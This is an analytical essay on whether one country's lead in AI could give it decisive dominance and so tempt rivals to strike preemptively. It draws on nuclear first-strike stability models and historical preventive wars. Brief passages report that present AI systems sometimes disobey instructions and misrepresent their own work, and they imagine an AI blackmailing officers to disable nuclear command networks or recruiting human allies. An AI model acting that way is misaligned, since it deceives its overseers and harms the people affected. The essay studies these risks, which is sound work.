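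Forethought's essay is mainly about a peaceful route to dominance. When machines can do all the work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so a large economy may grow at a faster *rate* than a small one. The essay models this as Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is initial output, t is time and k is a constant. Suppose two blocs begin with 60% and 40% of world output, and time is scaled so that the larger bloc's output would become infinite at t = 1. No real economy could reach that point, but in the model the larger bloc's share of the total rises to 67% at t = 0.5, 86% at t = 0.9 and 98% at t = 0.99.

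A country needs more than half of world output to win through economic growth, because otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, a leader could not win this way and would have to rely on what its AI could do for its armed forces directly.

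Better technology does not settle every war, either. The coalition that crushed the Iraqi army in 1991 left Iraq's government in power, and the United States failed to defeat the Taliban in twenty years of fighting. A weaker side can win a limited war by caring more and lasting longer. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on decisive leads for an online reading group, readers debated how much technology explained the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. One argued that a few hundred men with superior technology had overthrown empires, while others pointed to disease, captured leaders and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies too. These limits on technology matter most when the leader has to occupy a country or win over its people, and least when it only has to destroy the other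 side's forces. Whether AI would make that possible against a nuclear power is a separate question.

A leader may also become dangerous without being ahead in every field. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, argues that an AI could be unremarkable in most fields and still do enormous damage if it excelled at one "crucial capability", such as cyberwarfare, biological warfare or social manipulation. How capable it would need to be depends on the defences against it. He defines a **major strategic advantage** as one sufficient to pose a risk of global catastrophe, with ten million or more deaths.

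This partly answers the objection about factories, since a cyberweapon hardly needs any. It also means a rival may have reason to be afraid long before anyone could dominate the world. But several nuclear states have had the power to kill ten million people for decades, and it has not allowed any of them to rule the others. A narrow capability would amount to dominance only if it stopped the victim from retaliating. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a modest lead could become decisive, but they also think defence there might keep pace with attack, because both could move at the speed of AI.

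### Copying and theft

A follower does not have to rediscover everything the leader has learned. In his historical examples, Bostrom found gaps of a few months to a few years between the leading project and the next one, which leaves time for copying if progress is slow. Forethought considers this spread of technology the most convincing objection to its own argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on training techniques that American companies had developed. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that the model gave better answers when it used more computation, and even this graph helped others build similar systems. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers that a company sells to its customers.

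Commercial incentives also spread the technology. An American AI company could earn a great deal by having its systems tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but those robots, and the next generation they helped build, would then be in Germany. To keep the country's lead, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. It thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their export controls on AI chips.

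Spies could close the gap faster. Aschenbrenner was sure that a lead would be decisive, but in 2024 he also thought American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the key algorithms or the finished model. A state that stole an automated researcher could start its own intelligence explosion. In the formula, a successful theft cuts L to almost zero. The gap could then reopen, since Delaney notes that China has fewer chips and might not stay competitive even with the same models.

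A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that theft will get much harder once AIs do the research, because no human would know the important secrets, no human spy could join the staff, and a country deep in an intelligence explosion could fend off hackers. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. This argument leaves out the possibility of a preventive strike. It also depends on AIs keeping secrets reliably, but present systems sometimes disobey instructions and misrepresent their own work, according to Chan and colleagues. And it does not cover the earlier period, when thousands of employees still know how the systems work.

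Copying is a greater obstacle for a company than for a large state. In a guest section of Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He has since agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. The United States and China are therefore the strongest candidates for a decisive lead, and they are also the states best able to watch and hurt each other.

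### How long the window stays open

The weaker side's window for a first strike opens when it notices the threat and closes when an attack can no longer work. Suppose, for illustration, that it becomes alarmed when the leader's AI reaches a certain level, and that an attack becomes useless once the AI is a thousand times more capable than that. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. If capability doubles every four months, the window lasts more than three years. If it doubles every month, the window lasts ten months, and if it doubles every week, ten weeks. In the last case, a government that needed three months to study the evidence, reach a decision and prepare its forces would be too late.

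Delaney describes the same trade-off without numbers. If AI takes off too fast, China may have no warning, and if it takes off too slowly, the United States may never get a decisive lead for China to prevent. He expects a takeoff lasting months to years, which would probably give China time to notice and respond. The incentive to strike first is also greatest in that range. In his personal judgement, there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost completely disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

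The weaker power might not recognize the threat until late, which would leave it less time to act. AI companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that they could automate much of their research without outsiders seeing it. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. China's government might therefore fail to grasp the importance of an American project even if its spies reported on it accurately.

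A first strike might also follow a false alarm, since leaders act on what they believe, as Mueller pointed out. Faster AI progress could make such mistakes more likely because it probably gives each side more secrets worth hiding, according to *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's explanations for war to very rapid progress.

When the window for a first strike closes depends partly on physical work such as construction, which AI cannot speed up as much as software. Existing missiles can destroy a data centre until its owner has built defences or moved the work elsewhere. An attack might therefore remain physically possible for months after the leader's software had moved far ahead, unless the new AI could disable the attacker's weapons or command systems without much construction. Copies of the AI stored elsewhere could close the window sooner, if the leader would have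 enough chips left after an attack to run them.

If AI capability grows fast enough, a rival may not learn of the danger until it is too late to respond. A government that foresees this has one more reason to fight before the technology exists, as states sometimes do in Bas and Coe's 2012 model.

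## Can the threat of retaliation survive one side's rapid growth?

A government that fears being outpaced has less reason to hurry if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues gives the example of North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet is quite safe from invasion because of its nuclear forces. Fearon compares conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which size and strength tend to decide. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. If this stays true, a country could use AI to multiply its output many times over and still be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival safely, unless it could destroy the rival's weapons, cut them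 off from their commanders or shoot them down in flight.

### Survivable forces and equal forces

Two countries with identical arsenals can still be in great danger from each other. Suppose each keeps 100 missiles at known sites, with three warheads on each missile. By firing 67 missiles, either side could aim two warheads at every missile the other has and still have 33 missiles left. Whichever side waits may lose nearly all its missiles. Now suppose that one country has ten times as many missiles as the other, but both hide them so well that neither can find more than a few. Despite the imbalance, neither country could disarm the other by striking first.

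Wohlstetter wrote *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) when Western alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik had almost died down. An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine summarized his thesis: a country must base deterrence on the forces it would have left after a first strike, not on the forces it has before one.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) compared an unstable balance to a gunfight in the Old West. Either man can kill the other, but the one who shoots first may survive, so each has a reason to draw first and to fear that the other will. The survivor could honestly plead self-defence, even though the man he killed was also acting in self-defence. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by drawing early. A country may therefore be safer when its enemy's weapons, as well as its own, could survive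 a first strike.

### Reciprocal fear as a game

A small game with illustrative numbers, simpler than Schelling's own model, shows the mechanism. Peace is worth 1 to each side, and being struck without having launched a strike is worth 0. Striking an unready rival is worth *a*. If both sides strike at once, each gets *b*. Both *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1, so both sides like peace best.

Suppose one side puts the chance of an attack by the other at q. Waiting is then worth 1 − q on average, and striking is worth (1 − q)a + qb. Striking is better when

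**q > (1 − a)/(1 − a + b)**

With *b* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.8, a side strikes only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to attack. If better targeting raises *a* to 0.95, the threshold drops to 20%, although neither side has become more hostile. Survivable forces raise the threshold. When any attack brings devastating retaliation, *a* might be 0.1 and *b* only 0.02, and a side would have to be about 98% sure of an attack to gain by striking.

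Schelling asked whether a small fear of attack could feed on itself, even between rational players. Suppose each side's leaders will strike first if they think the risk of being attacked is above some threshold, and neither side knows the other's threshold. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens, a 15% chance that its threshold is 8%, a 30% chance that its threshold is 20%, and a 45% chance that its threshold is 50%. The 10% risk is enough to make leaders with the 8% threshold attack, which raises the total risk to 25%. Leaders with the 20% threshold then attack too, which raises it to 55%, enough to make even leaders with the 50% threshold attack. If the lowest threshold were 12% instead of 8%, the risk would stay at 10%.

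Schelling also gave each side a warning system. A more sensitive system catches more real attacks but produces more false alarms, and in his model a false alarm can start a war. A side that chooses its system's sensitivity on its own ignores the danger its false alarms create for the other, so both end up with more sensitive systems than they would choose together. In his symmetrical case, if the two had to use identical systems, they would do best to have none. An agreement to make the systems less sensitive would be hard to check, because much depends on how long a commander will wait to be sure, and the other side can't observe that. Nor could it observe the alarm threshold of an AI that interpreted radar data, since the threshold would be a setting in a program.

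### Kent and Thaler's index

Glenn Kent, a retired US Air Force general, and David Thaler of RAND devised a way to calculate how much a side gains by striking first. They published it in *First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1989), and Kent restated it in an analytical memoir (RAND, 2008). The usual calculation had compared what the Soviet Union would lose by attacking with what it would lose by leaving things as they were. Kent objected that in a crisis each government may be choosing between striking first and striking second.

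The calculation starts with the weapons each side would have left after a first strike by either side. The attacker first hits the targets where each weapon can destroy the most, such as submarines in port and bombers on the ground, and then hardened missile silos. Each side's remaining weapons then damage what Kent calls the other side's "value", which includes its population, war industries and leadership. Each extra weapon does less damage than the one before. Kent estimates that 2,000 weapons could destroy 80% of American value but only about 55% of Soviet value, which was more spread out.

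Each side's cost is

**C = D(own) + λ[1 − D(other)]**

where D is the share of a side's value that the war destroys. The second term counts the damage a side fails to do to its enemy. Kent weighted it at λ = 0.3 because he assumed that governments care more about limiting their own losses. If both sides suffer 70% damage, each has a cost of 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.79. With C₁ for the cost of striking first and C₂ for the cost of striking second, the index is

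**(C₁/C₂ for the United States) × (C₁/C₂ for the Soviet Union)**

A value of 1 means neither side would reduce its losses by striking first, and 0 means at least one side could fight without losses if it struck first.

The next table applies the formula to two invented countries, A and B. A first strike always does 90% damage. Retaliation does 80% damage if the victim's forces survive well, 40% if the strike destroys many of them, and 10% if it destroys nearly all.

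| Situation | A's cost, first / second | B's cost, first / second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces survive well | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Each can destroy many of the other's weapons | 0.43 / 1.08 | 0.43 / 1.08 | 0.16 |
| Only A can destroy nearly all of the other's weapons | 0.13 / 0.96 | 0.83 / 1.17 | 0.10 |

When A alone gains the power to disarm its rival, B, both countries have more to gain by striking first than when both forces were secure. Waiting has become more dangerous for B because it could hardly retaliate if A struck first, although B's own attack has become no more effective.

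Some of the RAND results went against common opinion. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) found that cutting the number of weapons did little for stability and could even reduce it, because the type of weapon and how it was based mattered more. Kent also found, but decided not to emphasize, that some cheating on arms treaties could be stabilizing. If each side knew that the other had extra missiles but not where they were, neither could destroy them. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concluded that nationwide missile defences, built in competition with the other side's missiles, generally eroded stability.

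Kent deliberately left out psychological stress, ambiguous information and misjudged intentions, which he thought nobody could quantify. In *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, Davis (1989) drew attention to the belief that war is inevitable or that the enemy will strike first. In the terms of the game above, the index accounts for *a* and *b* but not *q*.

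The index also depends on choices that could have been made differently. *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* (Canavan, 1997) notes that an analyst could use the difference between the costs of striking first and second instead of their ratio, or could use the cost of striking second alone, which gives very different results. Kent therefore used the index to compare alternative forces and made no claims about its absolute level.

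### How many weapons have to survive

These results depend heavily on the chance that each warhead destroys its target. For two equal forces of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, Canavan calculated a cost ratio of about 0.25 when that chance is high and 1 when it is 40%. But a high chance of destroying each target doesn't make a disarming strike reliable.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five survive. The chance that none survive is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

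| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that none of 10 survives | Chance that none of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

An attacker who wants to be 90% sure of destroying all 100 launchers must have a failure rate of no more than about one in a thousand per launcher. With only ten launchers to destroy, the failure rate can be as high as one in a hundred. Nuclear powers with small arsenals are therefore much more exposed to improvements in targeting than those with large ones.

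Missile defence changes the result considerably. If each surviving launcher fires one missile and the attacker's interceptors stop nine in ten, the chance that a given launcher delivers its weapon is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, and the chance that none of the 100 does is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. The strike or the defence alone would almost certainly fail to stop every weapon, but together they could give the attacker better than even odds of doing so, with a 39% chance of losing at least one city.

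This result depends heavily on the assumption that launchers survive independently of one another. If all 100 need an order sent through one command network, and an attack has a 10% chance of disabling that network, the chance that none of them fires back rises from 0.6% to more than 10%. Adding launchers hardly helps, because each new one needs the same order. A design flaw in one class of submarine, or a stolen code, would have a similar effect.

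Attackers have shared weaknesses too. Suppose the 95% comes from a single tracking system that has a 95% chance of finding every launcher and a 5% chance of being fooled by the enemy and finding none. The average is still five survivors, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.6% to 95%. A government would have to decide whether to stake its country on an attack that has a 5% chance of leaving all 100 launchers intact, and it could not check the 95% beforehand.

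### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nobody has attempted a disarming strike on a large nuclear arsenal, so the debate about whether AI could make one possible relies on physics, military experience and judgement. Aschenbrenner expected in 2024 that superintelligence would overturn deterrence. He imagined sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones that sabotage nuclear weapons in place, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon thinks each side's ability to destroy the other's cities, the essence of the nuclear age, is extremely hard to escape. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took a similar position in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez in November 2025, but gave more attention to what might happen if AI progress were very fast.

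#### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

An AI might combine data from thousands of underwater sensors and detect submarines' signatures that people would miss, while underwater drones and satellites also kept watch. It might also break into the systems navies use to communicate with their submarines. But Winter-Levy calls undersea physics "brutal". The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks nearly all electromagnetic radiation, so radar is little use. That leaves sound, which the ocean distorts and masks with noise. Submarines are already so quiet that they sometimes collide. A navy can also jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could ruin the attacker's plan.

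Missile launchers that move by road look easier to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, providing pictures that can be used to train an AI to recognize them. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the areas an attacker must search and strike by orders of magnitude. Lalwani answers that countermeasures can be cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or move the real ones under cloud cover. In a crisis it could even shoot at the attacker's satellites, although she concedes this would be provocative.

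Fearon adds that some things are unpredictable for any intelligence, such as a patrol route that a commander chooses by tossing a coin in a private room. Fearon also cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be too hard even for quantum computers. But a problem that is too hard to solve exactly may still have good approximate solutions. An approximation that found most of the launchers would greatly help an attacker limit damage, but it would not be enough for one who needed to find them all.

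Someone who expects superintelligence can reply that it might find methods nobody has thought of, and Winter-Levy accepts that possibility. Fearon answers that planning becomes impossible if people may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, because no defence could then be adequate. That is a fair objection to using such powers to justify a policy, but it is not evidence that they will never exist.

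#### Disabling command networks

An attacker could prevent retaliation by blocking the order to fire instead of destroying the weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, in their interview with Rodriguez, treat cyberattack as perhaps the most plausible way to do this. Better targeting does not threaten a bunker 700 metres underground, but a cyberattack might still disrupt the digital links between the leaders and their weapons.

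Fearon proposes separating command systems more rigorously from outside networks and protecting the necessary radio messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He also points out that cutting communications would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before anyone repaired the links.

AI might get past the separation by manipulating or blackmailing the people inside the system. Fearon says he has no answer to an AI that could reliably control people's minds, but adds that nuclear weapons might then not be among the five worst problems. Blackmail of one officer is much more plausible. The harm would depend on how many people had to cooperate in a launch and whether the order could be sent by a second route.

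The attacker can't test its malware on the real target. A program that worked against a copy of the network might fail against the original, and the attacker would learn this only after starting the war.

#### Perfecting missile defence

Fearon considers a perfect missile shield even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike. Opponents could use hypersonic missiles that change course at random, add decoys, or fire more missiles than the shield could track. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would solve the problem of numbers but would not stop a bomb that arrives by another route. A country that feared it could not rely on its missiles could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Fearon notes that Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its nuclear torpedo, Poseidon.

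Fearon doubts that an AI could also detect all the smuggling, writing that this "would really be something". His scepticism is reasonable, given how badly states do at stopping drugs. But some of his remedies would themselves be dangerous. A bomb hidden in a rival's capital would preserve the threat of retaliation, but it would also let its owner attack without warning. A government that found one would be unlikely to see it as defensive.

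#### Whether a leader would trust the plan

Even if a disarming strike has good odds on paper, a leader has to be persuaded to order it. Fearon argues that such a strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and could not be tested realistically, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. If 1,000 steps are all essential and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole plan works about 37% of the time. Attackers would build in backups, so the real odds could be better, but the attackers would not know by how much. Better simulations might help, though Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were more accurate or merely more convincing.

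Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI reported that it was certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were. To strike first, the president would have to believe that the AI was right and had identified every decoy, then fire hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani make the stronger case for now when the arsenal under threat is large and varied. They name specific obstacles and cheap remedies, whereas much of the opposing case depends on inventions that nobody can yet describe. Their case is weaker if the state has few launchers, or if the remedies take longer to put in place than the AI takes to improve.

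### While the deterrent is in doubt

Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is how fast AI progress turns into military advantage compared with how fast other states adapt. Either rapid AI progress or a slow bureaucracy could produce a dangerous interval. If new tracking software takes six months to enter service and the rival takes two years to build decoys and retrain its crews, the rival's forces are exposed for 18 months. He expects the attacker to face some delay too, since armed forces have to test a new capability and rehearse a plan that leaves no room for error.

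If a country filled the ocean with sensors or built a vast missile shield, its rival would see this and have time to respond. The rival might get no warning of software that extracts more from data the country already collects. It could then be vulnerable without knowing it, or fear a vulnerability that did not exist.

In the game above, peace was always worth 1. A government that expects to lose its deterrent values peace less, because it expects its rival to impose harsher terms later, as in the preventive-war inequality. If peace is worth v, the threshold becomes (v − a)/(v − a + b). Suppose striking first is worth 0.5 and a mutual strike is worth 0.2. With v = 1, the government attacks only if it puts the chance of being attacked above 71%. With v = 0.6, the threshold is 33%. If v falls below 0.5, it does better by attacking even if it sees no chance of being attacked.

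Before it reached that point, the government could disperse its forces. In his RAND memoir, Kent recommends that leaders regard early dispersal as stabilizing, because submarines at sea and missiles away from their bases are harder to destroy. But his index doesn't account for the alarm that dispersal could cause. Suppose dispersal would eventually reduce the rival's gain from a first strike from a = 0.95 to a = 0.8, and so raise its threshold for striking from 20% to 50%. Suppose also that the sight of submarines leaving port makes the rival put the chance of an attack at 30%. That would be below its threshold once dispersal was complete, but while most of the submarines were still in port, the threshold would remain near 20% and the rival would have a reason to strike at once. Kent preferred forces that are always hard to destroy and don't need a special order in a crisis.

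A government that fears for its command network could **delegate launch authority**, so that local commanders could fire if they lost contact with the capital. This would remove the single weak point but make a mistaken launch more likely. If 20 commanders each had a 0.5% chance of launching by mistake during a crisis, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be almost 10%. The rival would have to include that risk in its estimate of q. Automatic systems would avoid some human errors, but they would be subject to the false alarms that Schelling described, and people would have less time to notice one.

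The last possibility is to **act early**, while the deterrent still works. This could mean a nuclear first strike, though sabotaging the rival's AI programme might seem less desperate to a government. Fearon guesses that better first-strike prospects would rarely tempt a leader into a planned nuclear attack. He worries more about an intense crisis, or a war that has just begun, in which each side fears that the other will strike first. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes its rival is close to neutralizing its deterrent.

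If a state wrongly believed that its rival's software could find its submarines, the rival might want to show that it can't. But a convincing demonstration would reveal how the software works, and so how to hide from it. The rival may be unwilling to reveal this if it hopes to find the submarines one day.

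## Which side has struck first in past shifts of power?

In the models of Fearon and Powell, the declining side has the reason to attack, and secure nuclear forces can remove much of that reason. Real governments have faced the same choice many times. Their decisions provide historical evidence, but historians still disagree about what the leaders were thinking.

### Rival predictions

In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy sums up the declining side's reasoning as "better now than later". He adds that weak states rarely attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing, since they would probably lose. The most likely attacker should therefore be a state that is still strong but doesn't expect to stay that way.

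Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) builds this into a wider theory in which the number of great powers matters. When there are several, a declining state can hope to find allies against its rival later, and if it attacks now, it may exhaust itself while a third power stays out of the war. With only two great powers, both reasons to hold off are weaker, so Copeland thinks a preventive attack is more likely.

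Power transition theory predicts that the challenger will attack. A. F. K. Organski, who introduced the theory in 1958, thought peace was safest when one state was clearly dominant and most at risk when a dissatisfied challenger caught up. In *The War Ledger* (1980), he and Jacek Kugler reported that war broke out in half the periods when one leading contender was overtaking another, and in none of the other periods they examined. The theory does not easily explain why a challenger would fight at parity when it could wait and grow stronger. Michael Beckley suggested in 2023 that rising powers become aggressive once they realize they will not catch up. But a power in that position expects to decline, so his explanation is closer to Levy's than to Organski's.

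Stephen Van Evera argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that an impending shift in power tempts both sides to strike first. The declining side may attack while it still has the chance, and the rising side may attack because it expects that attack. He also thought leaders often imagine shifts that are not real.

### Germany and Russia in 1914

German generals were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come. According to Levy, they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to beat Russia and France together, because Russia would have reformed its army and modernized its railways by then. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before the Russian army had fully assembled, and better Russian railways would leave it less time to do so.

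Gottlieb von Jagow, the German foreign secretary, later recalled that in the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, asked him to bring about a preventive war while Germany could still win. Jagow said he refused. After the assassination at Sarajevo that June, Germany backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia and accepted the risk of war with Russia. Its leaders insisted on letting Russia mobilize first, so that Russia would be blamed, and then declared war.

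Power transition theorists usually describe the First World War as a rising Germany's challenge to Britain. Germany was gaining on Britain but losing ground to Russia, so the case could also seem to support the theory that declining powers strike first. At a meeting with the Kaiser in December 1912, Moltke, whose army would have to fight Russia, wanted war as soon as possible. Admiral Tirpitz, whose navy was still building up against Britain, asked for another eighteen months. Each man's advice fits what the declining-power theory would predict for the rival he had to fight. German leaders also worried that Britain would destroy their fleet before it was ready, as it had attacked the Danish fleet in 1807, but they did not attack Britain to prevent this.

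Russia's behaviour is harder to explain. If its power was growing relative to Germany's, it should have made concessions and waited. Levy asks whether the Russians misread the trend, looked at different elements of military power from the Germans, or put domestic politics first, but leaves the question open.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

The American officials who wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended didn't know how long they had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

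It was also unclear whether an American attack on the Soviet Union would work. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and around 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effect of the war plan at the time, which called for dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

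Calls for preventive war seem to have peaked after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In a Gallup poll of July 1950, just after the Korean War began, 14% of Americans wanted to declare war on the Soviet Union at once. The navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the administration disowned his speech. In January 1952 President Truman wrote in his private journal about giving Moscow a ten-day ultimatum and, if necessary, destroying Soviet and Chinese cities, but he never sent the ultimatum. An attack would have been more dangerous by then than in 1948, but the Soviet bomb and the war in Korea had made the threat much easier to picture. Fear of the future may be strongest after the best time to attack has passed.

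### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

In 1969 China, the weaker but rising power, struck first against the Soviet Union. China had tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had few means of delivering either. On 2 March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Many historians think Mao wanted to deter Soviet pressure with a sharp local attack and did not want a larger war.

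According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the Soviet leadership then seriously contemplated striking China's nuclear facilities. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to use very large nuclear weapons to end the Chinese threat for good, and that others feared an endless war against a huge population. In August another Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on the Chinese facilities. American officials replied publicly that an escalation would deeply concern them.

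The Soviet Union never carried out the strike. In September the Soviet premier flew to Beijing to meet his Chinese counterpart at the airport, and the two governments resumed talks about the border. Moscow may have been bluffing to get China to negotiate, but China's leaders did not assume so. In October they put their forces on alert and dispersed from the capital, in case the talks were cover for a surprise attack.

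### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

In June 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, a French-supplied civilian plant under international safeguards. Its prime minister, Menachem Begin, said afterwards that without the raid, Saddam Hussein would have built three to five bombs and Israel would have been lost. Fuhrmann records that Israel had proposed to Iran in 1977 that they strike Iraq's nuclear sites together, and that Iranian jets slightly damaged Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran.

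Experts still dispute what the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor achieved. In his 2006 article *The Osirak Fallacy*, Richard Betts saw no evidence that it delayed an Iraqi bomb and thought it might have hastened one. Iraq went on to enrich uranium in secret. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear plants in 1991, it missed some because it did not know they existed or where they were. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq still had no bomb by then. The dispute depends largely on whether Iraq could have diverted plutonium from a reactor that inspectors were watching, which nobody can settle.

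Israel's 2007 raid on Syria was a clearer success. Israel first asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor at al Kibar, which Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the mission would have been easy, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor alone, before it had started up. Syria bulldozed the ruins and is not known to have built a replacement. Civil war broke out there less than four years later, so the lack of a known replacement isn't due to the raid alone.

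Israel had to destroy only one plant in Iraq and one in Syria. In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann compared 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and found that the peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's programme. Attacks during wars caused less delay, often because the bombs missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. The successful attackers struck long before the target was close to a bomb, when their case in international law was weakest.

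### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Years before Israel attacked Iran, Fuhrmann named six nuclear facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. But June 2025 was a favourable time for Israel to strike, because it had damaged Iran's air defences the previous autumn and crippled Iran's ally Hezbollah. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States bombed the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan nine days later.

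The attack may have delayed Iran's ability to build a weapon by about six months. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times based on anonymous sources, American analysts had thought Iran could probably build a weapon in three to six months. After the attack, they thought it would need nine months to a year. Both estimates assume that Iran tries to build one. US intelligence agencies believe that Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, though Israel and some experts think it secretly kept parts of that programme going.

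Other estimates of the damage are much higher. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the Pentagon's spokesman put the delay at nearly two years. David Albright, a former UN inspector, told Reuters that Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had made it far less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. The lower estimates are based more on what survived. The bombing wrecked or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but nobody has since verified the whereabouts of some 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst, thinks most of it is probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

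The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, this time killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump cited the danger of an Iranian bomb as one reason. Two months of war did not change the American estimate, partly because the United States had mainly bombed conventional forces. Washington and Tehran agreed to a truce in April, and in June they reached a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and Washington would waive sanctions, as AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) reported. The deal soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz. In July, after American strikes had resumed, US intelligence thought they were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Talks were still deadlocked at the start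 of December, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

The attackers also lost much of their ability to monitor the programme. Iran has kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites since June 2025. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) admitted in a confidential report that it did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant Iran had declared at Isfahan, or whether the plant held nuclear material. It could not rule out that Iran had diverted uranium, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, and a new report had raised alarm about it, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). In the model of hidden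 arming, a state attacks when it thinks a secret weapon is likely enough, so a strike that delays a rival can still lead to another strike if it leaves the attacker less able to see what the rival is doing.

### What the statistics add

Germany, Israel and the United States all struck as declining powers, and only China struck while rising, in a border ambush. This supports Levy and Copeland's argument that declining powers are the ones with a motive to strike first. But scholars study these episodes because someone involved considered preventive war, so we can't tell from them how often a shift of power leads to an attack.

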